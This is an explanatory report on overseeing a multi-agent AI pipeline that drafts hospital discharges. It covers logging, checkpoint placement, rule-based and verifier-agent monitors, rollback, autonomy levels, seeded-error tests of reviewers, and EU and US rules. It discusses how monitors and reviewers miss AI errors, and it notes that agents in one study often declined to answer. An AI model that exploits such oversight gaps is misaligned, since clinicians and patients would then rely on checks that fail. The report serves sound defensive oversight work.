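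Searches are much more efficient, provided the important facts are in separate fields. A program could search the year's traces in minutes and list every discharge in which the patient received this anticoagulant and the kidney value was more than, say, seven days old. A search of free text would have to deal with "renal function normal", "kidneys fine" and many other phrases. According to Greptime, OpenTelemetry changed how it stores conversations partly because separate entries for every message had become hard to search.

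The hospital also has to assign someone to run these searches and follow up on the results. Searches find only the kinds of error that people have already thought of, so the assigned person should also read a few traces in full, starting with cases in which a physician changed the agents' work. Those traces may reveal a fault that also affected patients whose physicians made no changes.

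## Where to place human checkpoints and automated checks

A good log helps a hospital protect later patients, but the patient on the anticoagulant needs a person or a program to stop the order before it reaches the pharmacy. A three-minute review of every discharge already takes ten hours a day, so the hospital can't add more review everywhere. It has to choose where in the pipeline a person reviews the work, what she sees there and which checks software can do.

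### What a reviewer can see and undo at each point

Early checkpoints leave more time to correct an error, while later ones show more of the result.

| Checkpoint | What the reviewer sees | What she can still prevent | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the plan | The steps the agents intend to take | Everything | The plan is sensible, but an agent carries it out badly |
| Check a fact at a handoff | One value and its source | Everything later agents would build on it | The error is in a fact nobody chose to check |
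| Approve an irreversible action | The action and any evidence shown with it | The action | She gets too many requests or too little evidence |
| Review the final result | The summary and the order | Everything, if nothing has gone out yet | The documents share an error and agree |
| Sample finished cases | The full trace and perhaps the outcome | Mostly errors in later cases | The sample contains no case with the fault |
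| Stop and roll back | A reported error and the trace | Whatever the hospital can still recall | The report comes too late |

Having a person approve the plan makes sense when an orchestrator makes a different plan for each case. The discharge pipeline follows the same five steps every time, so someone needs to approve them when the hospital sets up the pipeline, but approving them 200 times a day would achieve nothing.

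Baydili and colleagues argue that human oversight matters most before irreversible or high-consequence actions and least as a nominal final review. In the discharge pipeline, the physician's one signature is both the check before such an action and the final review, so the checkpoint is in a good place. According to *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025), a reviewer at a handoff needs the relevant evidence, the proposed action, any unresolved uncertainty, and the authority to pause, reject or resume the work. The discharge physician sees the proposed action and has the authority, but isn't shown the evidence or what remains uncertain.

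### Comparing checkpoints by errors removed per hour

A hospital can compare checkpoints by how much harm each prevents per hour of reviewer time. Suppose n_k errors of kind k reach a checkpoint each day, the reviewer catches a share c_k of them, each would do harm h_k, and the check takes T hours a day. The value of the checkpoint is then:

V = Σ_k (n_k · c_k · h_k) / T

If all errors are equally harmful, h_k is 1 and V is the number of errors removed per hour. The formula assumes that reviewers properly correct the errors they catch.

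Suppose the final review catches 60% of the 9.8 wrong discharges a day. It removes 5.9 errors in ten hours, or 0.6 an hour.

A reviewer could instead compare a few key values from the record reader, such as kidney function and allergies, with the source record. If software shows both versions side by side with their dates, she might need 30 seconds per case. The record reader makes two consequential errors a day, so if she catches 90%, she removes 1.8 errors in 100 minutes, or about 1.1 an hour.

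The ranking can change when some errors are more dangerous than others. Suppose 20 of the 200 discharges include a high-risk drug such as the anticoagulant. Before approving each of these orders, a physician spends five minutes in the patient's record, and she catches 90% of the errors. If errors are spread evenly, about one of these 20 discharges contains an error. In the table's last column, an error involving a high-risk drug counts as five times as harmful as any other.

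| Check | Time a day | Errors removed | Per hour | Per hour, weighted by harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final review of all 200 cases | 10 hours | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 30-second comparison of key values | 1 hour 40 minutes | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Five-minute record check for 20 high-risk orders | 1 hour 40 minutes | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.6 |

The record check removes the fewest errors per hour but prevents the most harm. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* similarly argues for weighting errors by harm. Even if two tools act with equal independence, an error in an internal summary matters much less than one in what a patient reads before consenting to a trial.

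The formula undervalues sampling. Reading random traces would uncover only about 0.1 errors an hour, but if one of those traces leads an engineer to repair the record reader, that could prevent up to two errors a day from then on.

### Assumptions that would reverse the ranking

When errors are not weighted by harm, the 30-second comparison removes almost twice as many errors per hour as the final review. The table shows how much each assumption would have to change, with the others held constant, for the final review to do better.

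| Assumption | Value used | The final review does better if |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one comparison | 30 seconds | it takes more than 55 seconds |
| Record reader's errors caught by the comparison | 1.8 of 2 a day | it catches fewer than 1 of 2 |
| Time for one final review | 3 minutes | it takes less than 98 seconds and still catches 60% |
| Harm from the other agents' errors | Same as the record reader's | they are more than about twice as harmful |

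The 30-second assumption could easily be wrong. If the reviewer has to open the patient's record and find the values herself, she will probably need more than 55 seconds.

The comparison also catches only errors in the values it covers. TechTarget reports that the omissions in the Stanford pilot included diagnostic uncertainty that the summary did not fully convey and details that needed more emphasis. Comparing laboratory values would not reveal either problem.

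The final review's catch rate does not affect the ranking, because even if the physician caught every error, she would remove only 9.8 errors in ten hours. Doubling every agent's error rate would not change the ranking either, because both checks would then remove about twice as many errors.

A check that removes many errors per hour can still leave too many behind. In 100 minutes, a physician could compare key values in all 200 discharges and remove 1.8 errors, or do a final review of 33 and remove about one. The comparison still leaves about eight wrong discharges a day, so the hourly rate is mainly useful for deciding how to spend the next hour of review.

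### Why a second check of the same evidence adds little

The value of a check also depends on which checks the hospital already has. Suppose the hospital already reviews every final result, and that review catches 60% of the record reader's errors. The comparison then removes only 0.7 errors that would otherwise get through, or 0.4 an hour, which is a lower rate than the final review achieves.

But the final review may catch none of the record reader's errors, because the summary and order don't show where the values came from. To catch 60% of all errors, the physician would then have to catch about 75% of those made by the other four agents. The next table is based on this assumption and shows what happens when the hospital adds another check.

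| Checks in place | Extra reviewer time a day | Wrong discharges left a day |
|---|---|---|
| One final review | None | 3.9 |
| Two physicians each read the summary and order | 10 hours | 2.5 |
| Three physicians each read the summary and order | 20 hours | 2.1 |
| One final review and the 30-second comparison | 1 hour 40 minutes | 2.1 |

Adding readers cannot bring the number of wrong discharges below two a day, because none of them can see the record reader's errors. A hospital that assumed two readers missed errors independently would multiply 40% by 40% and expect only 1.6 wrong discharges a day to remain. The second physician may also read less carefully if she knows a colleague has already approved the case.

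For the same reason, a second dose-checking agent would not notice that the kidney value was old unless it fetched the laboratory result itself. It might still catch a mistake in the first agent's reasoning.

### Fixed rules between agents

Software can check the age of a result without using reviewer time on normal cases. A rule could stop any order for a drug cleared by the kidneys if the latest kidney function result is more than seven days old. The rule has to read the sample date directly from the laboratory system.

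Elina tested Maat, a checking tool that uses rules of this kind. Maat compares each handoff with a contract, a versioned record of what the workflow must preserve or obey, such as price limits, required fields and a customer's identity. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same handoff and settings always produce the same result. In one simulated insurance claim, Maat stopped a payment of €1,310 because the contract allowed only €810.

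A rule applied consistently can still repeat the same mistake. Elina read all 94 cases in which the tool stopped a workflow. In 45 cases it had caught the planted error, in 13 it had caught another genuine error, and one was a legitimate request for help. The other 35 were the false alarms mentioned earlier, and eight of those came from a rule that treated a correct empty answer, such as "no declared allergies", as missing information.

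The false alarms were especially damaging in the simulated hospital triage. Elina could fairly compare only nine of 25 pairs of runs, and in those the tool raised the score by 11%. When she counted every stop without a verified cause as failed work, the score across all the runs was 61% lower with the tool than without it. All of these tests used simulated work and a single language model, so we can't use them to predict how many false alarms a real hospital would get.

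In the discharge pipeline, how much reviewer time the rule takes depends on how many cases it stops. Suppose it catches 1.5 of the record reader's errors a day and a reviewer spends two minutes on each stopped case. If the rule stops 20 discharges a day, she spends 40 minutes and removes about 2.3 errors per hour of review, which is better than the 30-second comparison. If it stops 60, she spends two hours and removes only about 0.8 per hour.

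Choosing the age limit therefore takes clinical judgement. A seven-day limit may be too long for a patient whose kidneys are failing quickly and needlessly short for one who has been stable for years.

Elina recommends running new rules in "warn" mode at first, so that the tool records what it would have stopped but lets the work continue. Once staff have corrected the rules, they can let the tool stop cases or send them to a reviewer. The hospital should keep its existing checks while the tool is in warn mode, since a warning in a log would not stop the anticoagulant order.

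Fixed rules catch only errors that someone has described in advance. For example, a rule that limits the age of laboratory results would not detect that a summary had left out a diagnosis.

### Verifier agents and tiered supervision

A verifier agent can check things that are hard to write as rules, such as whether a summary fairly describes an illness. But its verdict is uncertain, and Elina points out that the verifier can fail in the same ways as the agents it judges.

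In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) arrange verifier agents in three tiers, modelled on how nurses, physicians and specialists share work. One agent chooses the medical roles a case needs, and another assigns each role to a tier. Each verifier then reports a risk level from low to critical, its confidence from 0 to 1, its reasoning and whether the case should go to a higher tier.

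The system proposes sending a case to the next tier if any agent in the current tier requests it or if the agents agree on it. The next tier can accept the case or return it with comments. A final agent reads all the opinions and decides, and the system can also refer a case to a human clinician.

The researchers tested the system on five healthcare safety benchmarks. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gave the intended answer to 62.0% of medical triage questions, while the best alternative reached 57.1%. On prompts designed to provoke unsafe or inaccurate medical answers, it responded appropriately 64.6% of the time, compared with 60.6% for the best alternative. The gains on the other benchmarks were smaller.

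Removing the first tier of agents reduced safety the most on a medical ethics benchmark, which may be partly because that tier had three agents and the top tier had only one. Putting the strongest models in the first tier worked almost as well as using them in every tier. A hospital that can afford only one strong verifier might therefore put it early in the pipeline. This also fits the finding by Xie and colleagues that more work has already been affected when an intervention comes late.

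These benchmarks do not test whether verifiers detect an outdated value. The higher tiers use the same case description as the first, so the undated kidney value could pass all three.

Agents in the system often asked for human review even when they were highly confident. Requests made with confidence above 0.90 mostly concerned cases that the system rated as high or critical risk. In the discharge case, the dose checker would probably be confident that the full dose suits normal kidney function, so the physician wouldn't see the order if the system sent her only uncertain cases. Sending her every order for a high-risk anticoagulant would at least give her a chance to catch the error.

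An AI system's confidence may be a better guide to which cases need human review when the system examines the original evidence. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) describes proposals for AI to handle the cases where its confidence is high and clinicians to take the rest. One approach improved sensitivity by 2.6% and specificity by 1.0% compared with unaided radiologists. A system that reads a scan can be less confident when the scan is unclear, but nothing in the number 92 shows whether the laboratory measured it yesterday or 14 months ago.

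Kim, Jeong and colleagues also tested the system with clinicians, whose feedback raised its triage accuracy from 40% to 60%, but two in five answers were still wrong. The 60% figure measures accuracy after feedback, not the share of the agents' errors that clinicians noticed.

### Corrections that arrive late

If agents revise their answers over several rounds, a verifier may send a correction for an answer that has already changed. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, models this problem with a network of agents whose estimates influence one another. Leaving out constant outside influences, the model reduces to equations of this form, where x_t is an error in round t:

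x_{t+1} = a · x_t − β · x_{t−δ}

Here, a is the share of the error that would carry over to the next round without the verifier, β is the strength of the correction, and δ is the delay in rounds. Because the correction is based on an old error, a strong correction can overshoot.

Suppose an estimate has been one unit too high for several rounds, a is 1, and the verifier is two rounds late. With β at 0.8, the estimate is 1.4 units too low after three rounds and 2.2 units too high after eight, and the swings keep growing. With β at 0.3, the swings shrink. When a is close to 1, keeping the swings from growing requires a β below about 0.62 for a delay of two rounds and below about 0.35 for a delay of four.

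The experiments give this only limited support. When a program calculated the corrections for agents that were estimating numbers, errors varied more with the longer delay in five of six models. In a separate test with 400 factual questions, Itkin could not tell whether a longer delay increased or reduced the variation in errors, largely because the agents often declined to answer.

The discharge pipeline runs once in a fixed sequence, so it would not produce these swings, but a late correction would come too late for the order. The model is more relevant to systems whose agents debate or revise a shared answer. Those agents could wait for the verifier's reply, or the verifier could recheck the latest answer before anyone applies the correction.

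Itkin also studies where to place a limited number of agents that have access to verified evidence. Adding them one at a time, each in the best remaining position, achieves at least 63% of the best possible improvement on a mathematical measure of coherence. This guarantee does not apply directly to the size of the errors.

A hospital could still use the same method but measure errors removed per hour. It would add the check with the highest rate, recalculate the rates of the others and repeat. It would recalculate because one check may already catch the errors another would find, as with the final review and the comparison of key values.

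### Stopping and rolling back

Some errors will pass every check, so the hospital also needs a way to undo an action. Before the physician signs, she can discard the draft. After that, the pharmacy can cancel the order until it hands over the drug. Once the patient has gone home, someone has to call them, and nobody can take back the doses they have already swallowed. A short delay between signing and dispensing would leave more time to cancel, but patients would wait longer to leave.

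*Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents*, a checklist for computer security teams, recommends requiring approval for any action that can't be undone quickly, however certain the AI seems. It also recommends naming in advance who can undo a wrong action, and making actions reversible where possible, for example by disabling a firewall rule instead of deleting it. Similarly, the medication reconciler could mark a medicine as suspended instead of removing it from the list, so a physician could see and reverse the change.

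If staff only cancelled the order, the discharge summary would still state that kidney function was normal, and the family doctor might already have a copy. Staff can use the full trace to find every document and order that depended on the old kidney value, then correct them and tell whoever received them.

If the fault affects many patients, the hospital may need to stop the whole pipeline. Staff would then have to write 200 discharge summaries a day by hand, which would take 50 to 100 hours at 15 to 30 minutes each. A hospital whose only option is to switch everything off will probably hesitate too long, so it also needs a way to stop part of the pipeline. It could stop the pipeline only for the 20 discharges with high-risk drugs and prepare those by hand, which would take five to ten hours.

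Software can make some of these stops automatically. Maat has a "circuit breaker" that cuts off an agent when it keeps failing. In a separate test, it always cut off an agent built to fail repeatedly and never a healthy one. In the six simulated workflows, however, agents' failure histories carried over into new trials and made the tool apply its strictest checks. Those checks missed source references that the agents had supplied, which caused 22 of the 35 false alarms. Staff who restart an agent after a repair should therefore clear its failure history.

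### Matching checkpoints to an agent's authority

Hospitals also need to decide which actions require a human decision. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu, 2026) proposes a five-level scale of clinical autonomy. The examples and checkpoints in the table show how a hospital might apply it to discharges.

| Level | Example | Possible checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| A0: informational support | The record reader collects laboratory results | Fixed rules for sources and dates |
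| A1: advisory decision support | The medication reconciler suggests a dose | A physician compares the dose with the evidence |
| A2: human-confirmed execution | The order drafter prepares an order that goes out when a physician signs | Informed approval of each order |
| A3: bounded delegated action | A system renews certain low-risk medicines without a signature | Fixed limits, automatic stops and sampling |
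| A4: adaptive autonomous management | A system adjusts treatment over weeks as new results arrive | Continuous monitoring and regular decisions on whether it may continue |

The level applies to each task and action, so one agent can have several levels. The order drafter might stay at A2 for anticoagulants and move to A3 for skin cream. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* similarly proposes using clinical risk to separate actions agents may take automatically from those that need confirmation or escalation. Its examples of low-risk automatic work include monitoring laboratory values and identifying missing tests. Such checks could have revealed that the anticoagulant patient needed a new blood test.

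An agent reaches A2 when it prepares an order that the system can carry out once someone approves it. The approval must be explicit, informed and specific to the case. The pipeline follows this pattern but does not fully meet the conditions. The discharge physician's signature is explicit and specific, but it is hard to call it informed when her screen does not show how old the kidney value is.

At A3, the system acts without a person approving each case at the time. A hospital could move to A3 by accident if it reviewed only flagged discharges and let physicians sign the rest as a batch. It would then need the controls for A3, although its policy might still describe the pipeline as human-approved.

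Liu's scale is a proposal, and Liu calls for independent studies of whether people classify the same system the same way and how the scale affects care. A label such as "level 2" may also mean different things on different scales. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* runs from L0 to L5 and places the change from advice to delegated execution at Level 3. A hospital should therefore ask a supplier what the system can do without approval.

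*A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* finds that existing frameworks do not clearly define how human oversight should change as AI systems become more autonomous. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* reports that the association published non-binding guidance in October 2026 that ties an agent's authority to evidence of its performance. The guidance also bases accountability partly on what each person knew and could have prevented. By that standard, a physician who could not see the date would bear less of the responsibility, even though she signed.

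A hospital can make this authority temporary. The security checklist recommends giving each autonomy level an expiry date, after which the system returns to case-by-case approval unless someone renews the level. It also suggests reviewing the level after a set number of reversals, such as two in a quarter. At the assumed error rates, physicians in the discharge hospital would correct more than two orders or summaries on the first day, which is a good reason to keep the pipeline at A2.

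However, a hospital should check each fact according to the riskiest action that depends on it, not only the authority of the agent that supplies it. In the discharge pipeline, the record reader has the lowest level of authority because it only collects information, so a hospital that considered authority alone might give it the weakest check. This would leave the most important gap in the pipeline, because the kidney value it collects determines the anticoagulant order that the physician signs at A2. The kidney value therefore needs as much scrutiny as the order.

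## Testing whether the oversight works

The comparison of checkpoints assumed that the physician catches 60% of wrong discharges. A hospital can measure the actual share by planting known errors in the work and counting how many the reviewers find. Hospitals can rarely determine this share from the records they already keep.

### Why the usual evidence proves little

A hospital that has to defend its oversight will probably start with the reviewer's name on each case. The name shows who is responsible for the check but not whether she can do it. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before use. The article calls the assumption behind this recommendation fragile, because these clinicians already work at the limits of their time and attention.

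Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists four conditions for effective review: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. A reviewer's signature is evidence only of authority. Passi and Singh similarly point out that a pause button doesn't help a user who can't tell when to press it.

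Like approval rates, override rates are weak evidence that oversight works. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* includes physicians' overrides among the things to monitor after deployment, and a sudden change in them is worth investigating. But a physician who rejected an average of 9.8 of the 200 daily discharges at random would have the same override rate as a perfect reviewer and catch only about one wrong discharge every two days.

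A lack of complaints may only mean that nobody has connected the harm to the discharge. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes complaints and reports of serious incidents as unlikely to be sufficient on their own. If the physicians caught none of the wrong discharges and one in 200 led to a complaint, the hospital would receive about 1.5 complaints a month, and nearly one month in four would pass without any (e^−1.47 = 0.23).

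### Planted errors in airports and breast screening

Airports have long tested their security screeners with fake threats. In threat image projection, the X-ray system adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. When a screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether the item was planted. If it was, she checks the bag again without the added picture.

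*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed four years of results from a European airport. The system had planted threat images in about 2.9% of bags, and 728 screeners had responded to 1,199,838 of them, or about 1,650 each. The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners' scores on the planted images predicted how they did in almost 1,200 of these covert tests, which is good evidence that the scores reflect real performance. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite had less clear results, with a correlation of 0.31 in one analysis and none in another dataset.

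The airport's system recorded only hits and misses, so a screener who pressed the button for every second bag would have scored well. Some systems also show stored images of harmless bags, which lets the airport count false alarms. A hospital needs to count false alarms too, because a physician who rejects many correct discharges creates work and delays patients.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe also tested radiologists with hidden cases in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half of the cases were cancers. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in routine work and 12% in the later session.

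That difference is a reason to be careful with announced tests. British breast-screening readers regularly take one called PERFORMS, in which everyone reads the same set of difficult cases. Chen, Dong and Gale (2014), in *Are abnormalities missed in the PERFORMS self-assessment scheme*, report average detection rates of 82%, 86% and 93% in three rounds of 120 cases, each with about 700 readers. Readers also gave false positives on 15.6% of the normal cases. Such a test is useful for comparing readers and finding gaps in their knowledge, but it probably overestimates how many cancers they find in ordinary work.

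### A test for the discharge pipeline

The hospital should base its seeded errors on known failures, drawing on physicians' corrections, incident reports and faults engineers have found in traces. In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) recommend a large collection of planted items that represents what screeners need to find. For discharges, that means including omissions and outdated results as well as obvious dosing errors.

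An engineer plants an error at the record reader by copying a past case, replacing that agent's output with an old kidney value and letting the other four agents run. The summary and the order then agree, as they would in a real failure. If the engineer changed only the finished summary, it might contradict the order and make the error too easy to find. A later agent may correct the planted error, so a clinician who is not taking part in the test has to confirm that each finished case is still wrong.

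No order with a planted error may reach a patient. Each test case needs an identifier that the pharmacy's system always rejects, and the hospital should test this block before it plants the first error. Using past cases under invented names adds further protection. This works best where physicians already sign discharges for patients they have not met, such as at weekends, because elsewhere an unfamiliar name would reveal the test.

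The hospital could instead plant errors in drafts for current patients, as airports do with real bags. This would also test whether a physician's memory of the ward round helps her catch them. The software would hold the order until she had reviewed the unaltered version. But a fault in that software could send a wrong prescription for a real patient, so the hospital should start with past cases.

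Each day for 20 days, the hospital could add four test cases, two with seeded errors and two correct, at random times on the usual screen. Only the people running the test would know which cases these were. After the physician had made her decision, the screen would show that the case was a test, so that she did not phone the ward about it.

Suppose the reviewers produce these results:

| Where the error starts | Seeded error | Planted | Caught |
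|---|---|---|---|
| Record reader | Laboratory result that is out of date | 8 | 0 |
| Medication reconciler | Regular medicine missing from the list | 8 | 5 |
| Dose checker | "Pass" for a dose too high for the patient's weight | 8 | 6 |
| Summary writer | Diagnosis from this admission left out | 8 | 6 |
| Order drafter | Medicine ordered twice a day instead of once | 8 | 7 |
| All | | 40 | 24 |

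The reviewers caught 60% of the errors overall, but they missed all eight outdated results (first row), which matters more to the patient on the anticoagulant. They caught 24 of the 32 other errors.

If reviewers reject two of the 40 correct test cases, their false rejection rate is 5%. At that rate, they would reject about 9.5 correct discharges on a normal day.

The hospital should also record how long reviewers take to find each error. If they need six minutes to find a missing medicine, they will probably miss it when they have three minutes per case.

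Reviewers should mark the part of the summary or order that they think is wrong and say where they think the error came from. The marked passage shows whether a physician found the planted error or rejected the case for another reason. A physician who finds the error but names the wrong source should still count as having caught it. The hospital can also give the traces to the engineers who investigate failures and check whether they identify the source correctly, since it knows where it planted the error.

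Some physicians will notice an error but correct it badly, for example by reducing the dose too far. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of clinical AI decisions and their correction, gives one score for whether the original error persists and another for whether a new problem has appeared. The judges do not know which version of the system produced each case. In a pilot, ten annotators rated the same 50 errors to measure how well they agreed. A hospital could have two clinicians score each correction in the same way.

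### How many seeded errors are enough

A catch rate measured on 40 errors is imprecise. A common formula for its 95% confidence interval, the Wilson interval, is:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of seeded errors and z is 1.96. If reviewers catch 24 of 40 errors, the interval runs from about 45% to 74%. If the hospital's target is 80%, it can conclude that its reviewers fall short.

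The reviewers caught none of the eight outdated results, which gives an interval of 0% to 32% for the share they catch. They caught 24 of the 32 other errors, which gives an interval of 58% to 87%. Eight cases are therefore enough to show that the reviewers are worse at finding outdated results, but not to tell whether they catch none of them or a quarter.

Showing that a change has helped takes more errors, because both measured rates are uncertain. Suppose the hospital adds the date of the kidney value to the screen and wants to compare catch rates before and after. With p₁ and p₂ as the two true rates and p̄ as their average, each group needs about this many errors:

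n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real and a 5% risk of reporting one when there is none.

| True catch rates | Seeded errors in each group | Days per group at two a day |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 90% | 32 | 16 |
| 60% and 80% | 82 | 41 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 | 178 |

Telling 60% from 80% therefore takes 164 seeded errors and almost three months.

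These numbers hold only if every response is independent, but responses from the same physician tend to be similar. If four physicians each see ten of the 40 errors and the correlation between one physician's responses is 0.1, the test provides about as much information as 21 independent responses (40 / (1 + 9 × 0.1)). The interval around 60% then widens to 39–78%. Spreading the errors across all 20 physicians is better.

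Judging individual physicians takes far more data. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than 10% of them. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, and 0.7 is enough only for a first indication. Buser and colleagues advise at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for someone's job. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability r₂ of a test k times as long as one with reliability r₁:

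r₂ = k · r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) · r₁)

By this formula, reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes about 171 planted images, and reaching 0.9 takes about 386. If 20 physicians shared two seeded errors a day, each would see one every ten days and need almost three years to see 100. The hospital can therefore use the test to judge its screen, its schedule and its pipeline, but not to rank its physicians.

### Deception, workload and raised alertness

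Staff may object that the hospital is deceiving them. The hospital can tell them beforehand that tests take place, who sees the results and how they will be used, and keep only the timing secret. The airport screeners in Buser's study knew they were being monitored. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, but a hospital would have so few results per physician that it would be punishing people largely for bad luck. Physicians who feared punishment would also have a reason to look for test cases instead of reviewing normally.

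Reviewing the four extra cases takes only 12 minutes a day. Preparing all 80 cases takes longer, at 40 hours in total if each needs half an hour of a clinician's or an engineer's time.

A more serious problem is that people may check more carefully when they expect a test. Evans and colleagues kept test cases rare enough that they barely changed how often radiologists saw a cancer. In the discharge pipeline, two seeded errors and two correct cases a day would raise the share of wrong discharges only from 4.9% to 5.8%. But physicians who know about the test may still be more alert, so the measured catch rate could be higher than in a normal month.

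Airports plant test items partly to make screeners more alert. Screeners see threats more often as a result, and feedback is meant to keep them motivated. If a hospital plants errors all year, the extra alertness becomes part of its normal oversight, but if it tests for one month and then stops, it should expect a lower catch rate afterwards.

Reviewers can also learn to recognise the test cases. Screeners in a study cited by Buser and colleagues thought about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic. The airport in their own study replaced at least 10% of its images every year, and a hospital needs to add new errors too. The hospital can check how realistic its seeded errors are by having experts review a random sample of signed discharges against the patient records. If the physicians caught 60% of the seeded errors but a much smaller share of the real ones, the seeded errors were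 too easy.

### Comparing the reviewer and the system with each alone

A good catch rate does not prove that the hospital is better off with the pipeline. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns against assuming that people and machines always work better together. It calls oversight effective when human involvement has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. To show such an effect, the hospital has to compare results with and without the reviewer.

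The pipeline alone gets 4.9% of discharges wrong, and a review that catches 60% of the faulty discharges reduces the error rate to 2.0%. Suppose physicians who prepare discharges by hand get 1.5% wrong. The review would then make the pipeline much safer, but still less safe than physicians working by hand. The hospital might accept the higher error rate in return for the time the pipeline saves, provided it knows about the difference.

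Measuring such a small difference directly is impractical. By the same formula, the hospital would need about 10,800 discharges in each group, and writing that many by hand would take 2,700 to 5,400 hours.

A smaller test could use past cases that contain a known trap, such as a kidney result from the previous year. The pipeline handles each case alone, one group of physicians prepares the discharges from the record, and a second group reviews the pipeline's drafts. Experts then judge the finished discharges without knowing who produced them. With 82 cases per group, the hospital could distinguish a success rate of 60% from one of 80%. The test would show how well each arrangement handles these traps, but not how often discharges go wrong overall.

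### Oversight after deployment

Hospitals seem to do little testing of this kind. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) cites a review of clinical AI deployments in which none of 12 studies described a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight, although nearly all of the projects had involved clinicians during development and testing. Yesil does not name the review, so the finding is hard to check. The deployments may have had oversight that the studies did not mention, since research articles often cover little of what happens after launch.

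*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after implementation in 2024, most of them without a continuous check for declining performance. *Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* (2026) searched for studies in which clinicians give feedback on or adjust AI outputs after deployment, and only 15 of 3,466 records met its criteria. The review looked for a fairly specific kind of system, so the small number reflects the state of research more than hospital practice.

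*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* compares continuous monitoring to the routine quality control of medical imaging equipment. Seeded errors would fit easily into such a routine, with a few every week and a larger test after each change to the agents or the screen.

### What the law asks for

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to interpret, override and stop them, and to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the systems. According to Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, keep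 its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents.

A hospital that buys the discharge pipeline would be a deployer. If it builds the pipeline itself and puts it into use under its own name, it would probably have the provider's duties as well.

None of these articles sets a minimum catch rate or requires seeded errors, but a test would help to show whether the hospital meets several of the duties:

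| Article | What a seeded-error test helps to show | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Whether staff can trace a known error through the log | Whether the system records events throughout its use |
| 14 | Whether reviewers reject wrong advice on the screen they normally use | Whether they can stop the system in an emergency |
| 26 | Whether the assigned reviewers find errors under normal conditions | Training records, log retention and incident reports |

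The outcome of the test can also count against the hospital. If reviewers catch none of the outdated results, the hospital has documented a weakness and will find it hard to justify leaving the screen unchanged.

These duties do not apply yet because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the original date as 2 August 2026. AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. The National Law Review lists medical devices among the Annex I products. Software that checks doses and drafts prescriptions would probably count as a medical device, so the 2028 date is more likely to apply to the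 discharge pipeline. Emergency triage systems are listed in Annex III.

Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to design oversight as if the system were acting alone. This advice is useful before either date, although the EDPS states that its guidance is not a legal interpretation.

In the United States, federal law has no general equivalent of Article 14, and the rules depend largely on whether software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from that category. Among other conditions, the software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendations themselves. The discharge pipeline would have difficulty meeting this condition, because the physician's screen does not show the kidney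 value behind the dose. A seeded-error test could give the hospital or its supplier evidence of how far reviewers rely on the recommendation, although the legal question concerns what the software is intended to do.

Software that falls outside device regulation depends largely on the hospital's own checks. Cognizant gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which the FDA had not cleared and only hospitals governed.

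FDA clearance does not show whether reviewers catch errors either. Manufacturers bring most AI devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing product. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports that researchers found evaluations of patient outcomes for only three of 1,357 cleared devices. The FDA has also published a discussion paper on evaluating devices that use generative AI before sale and monitoring them afterwards, and invited comments until 19 October 2026. The paper creates no duties, so an American hospital that wants to know what share of errors its reviewers catch will have to measure it voluntarily.
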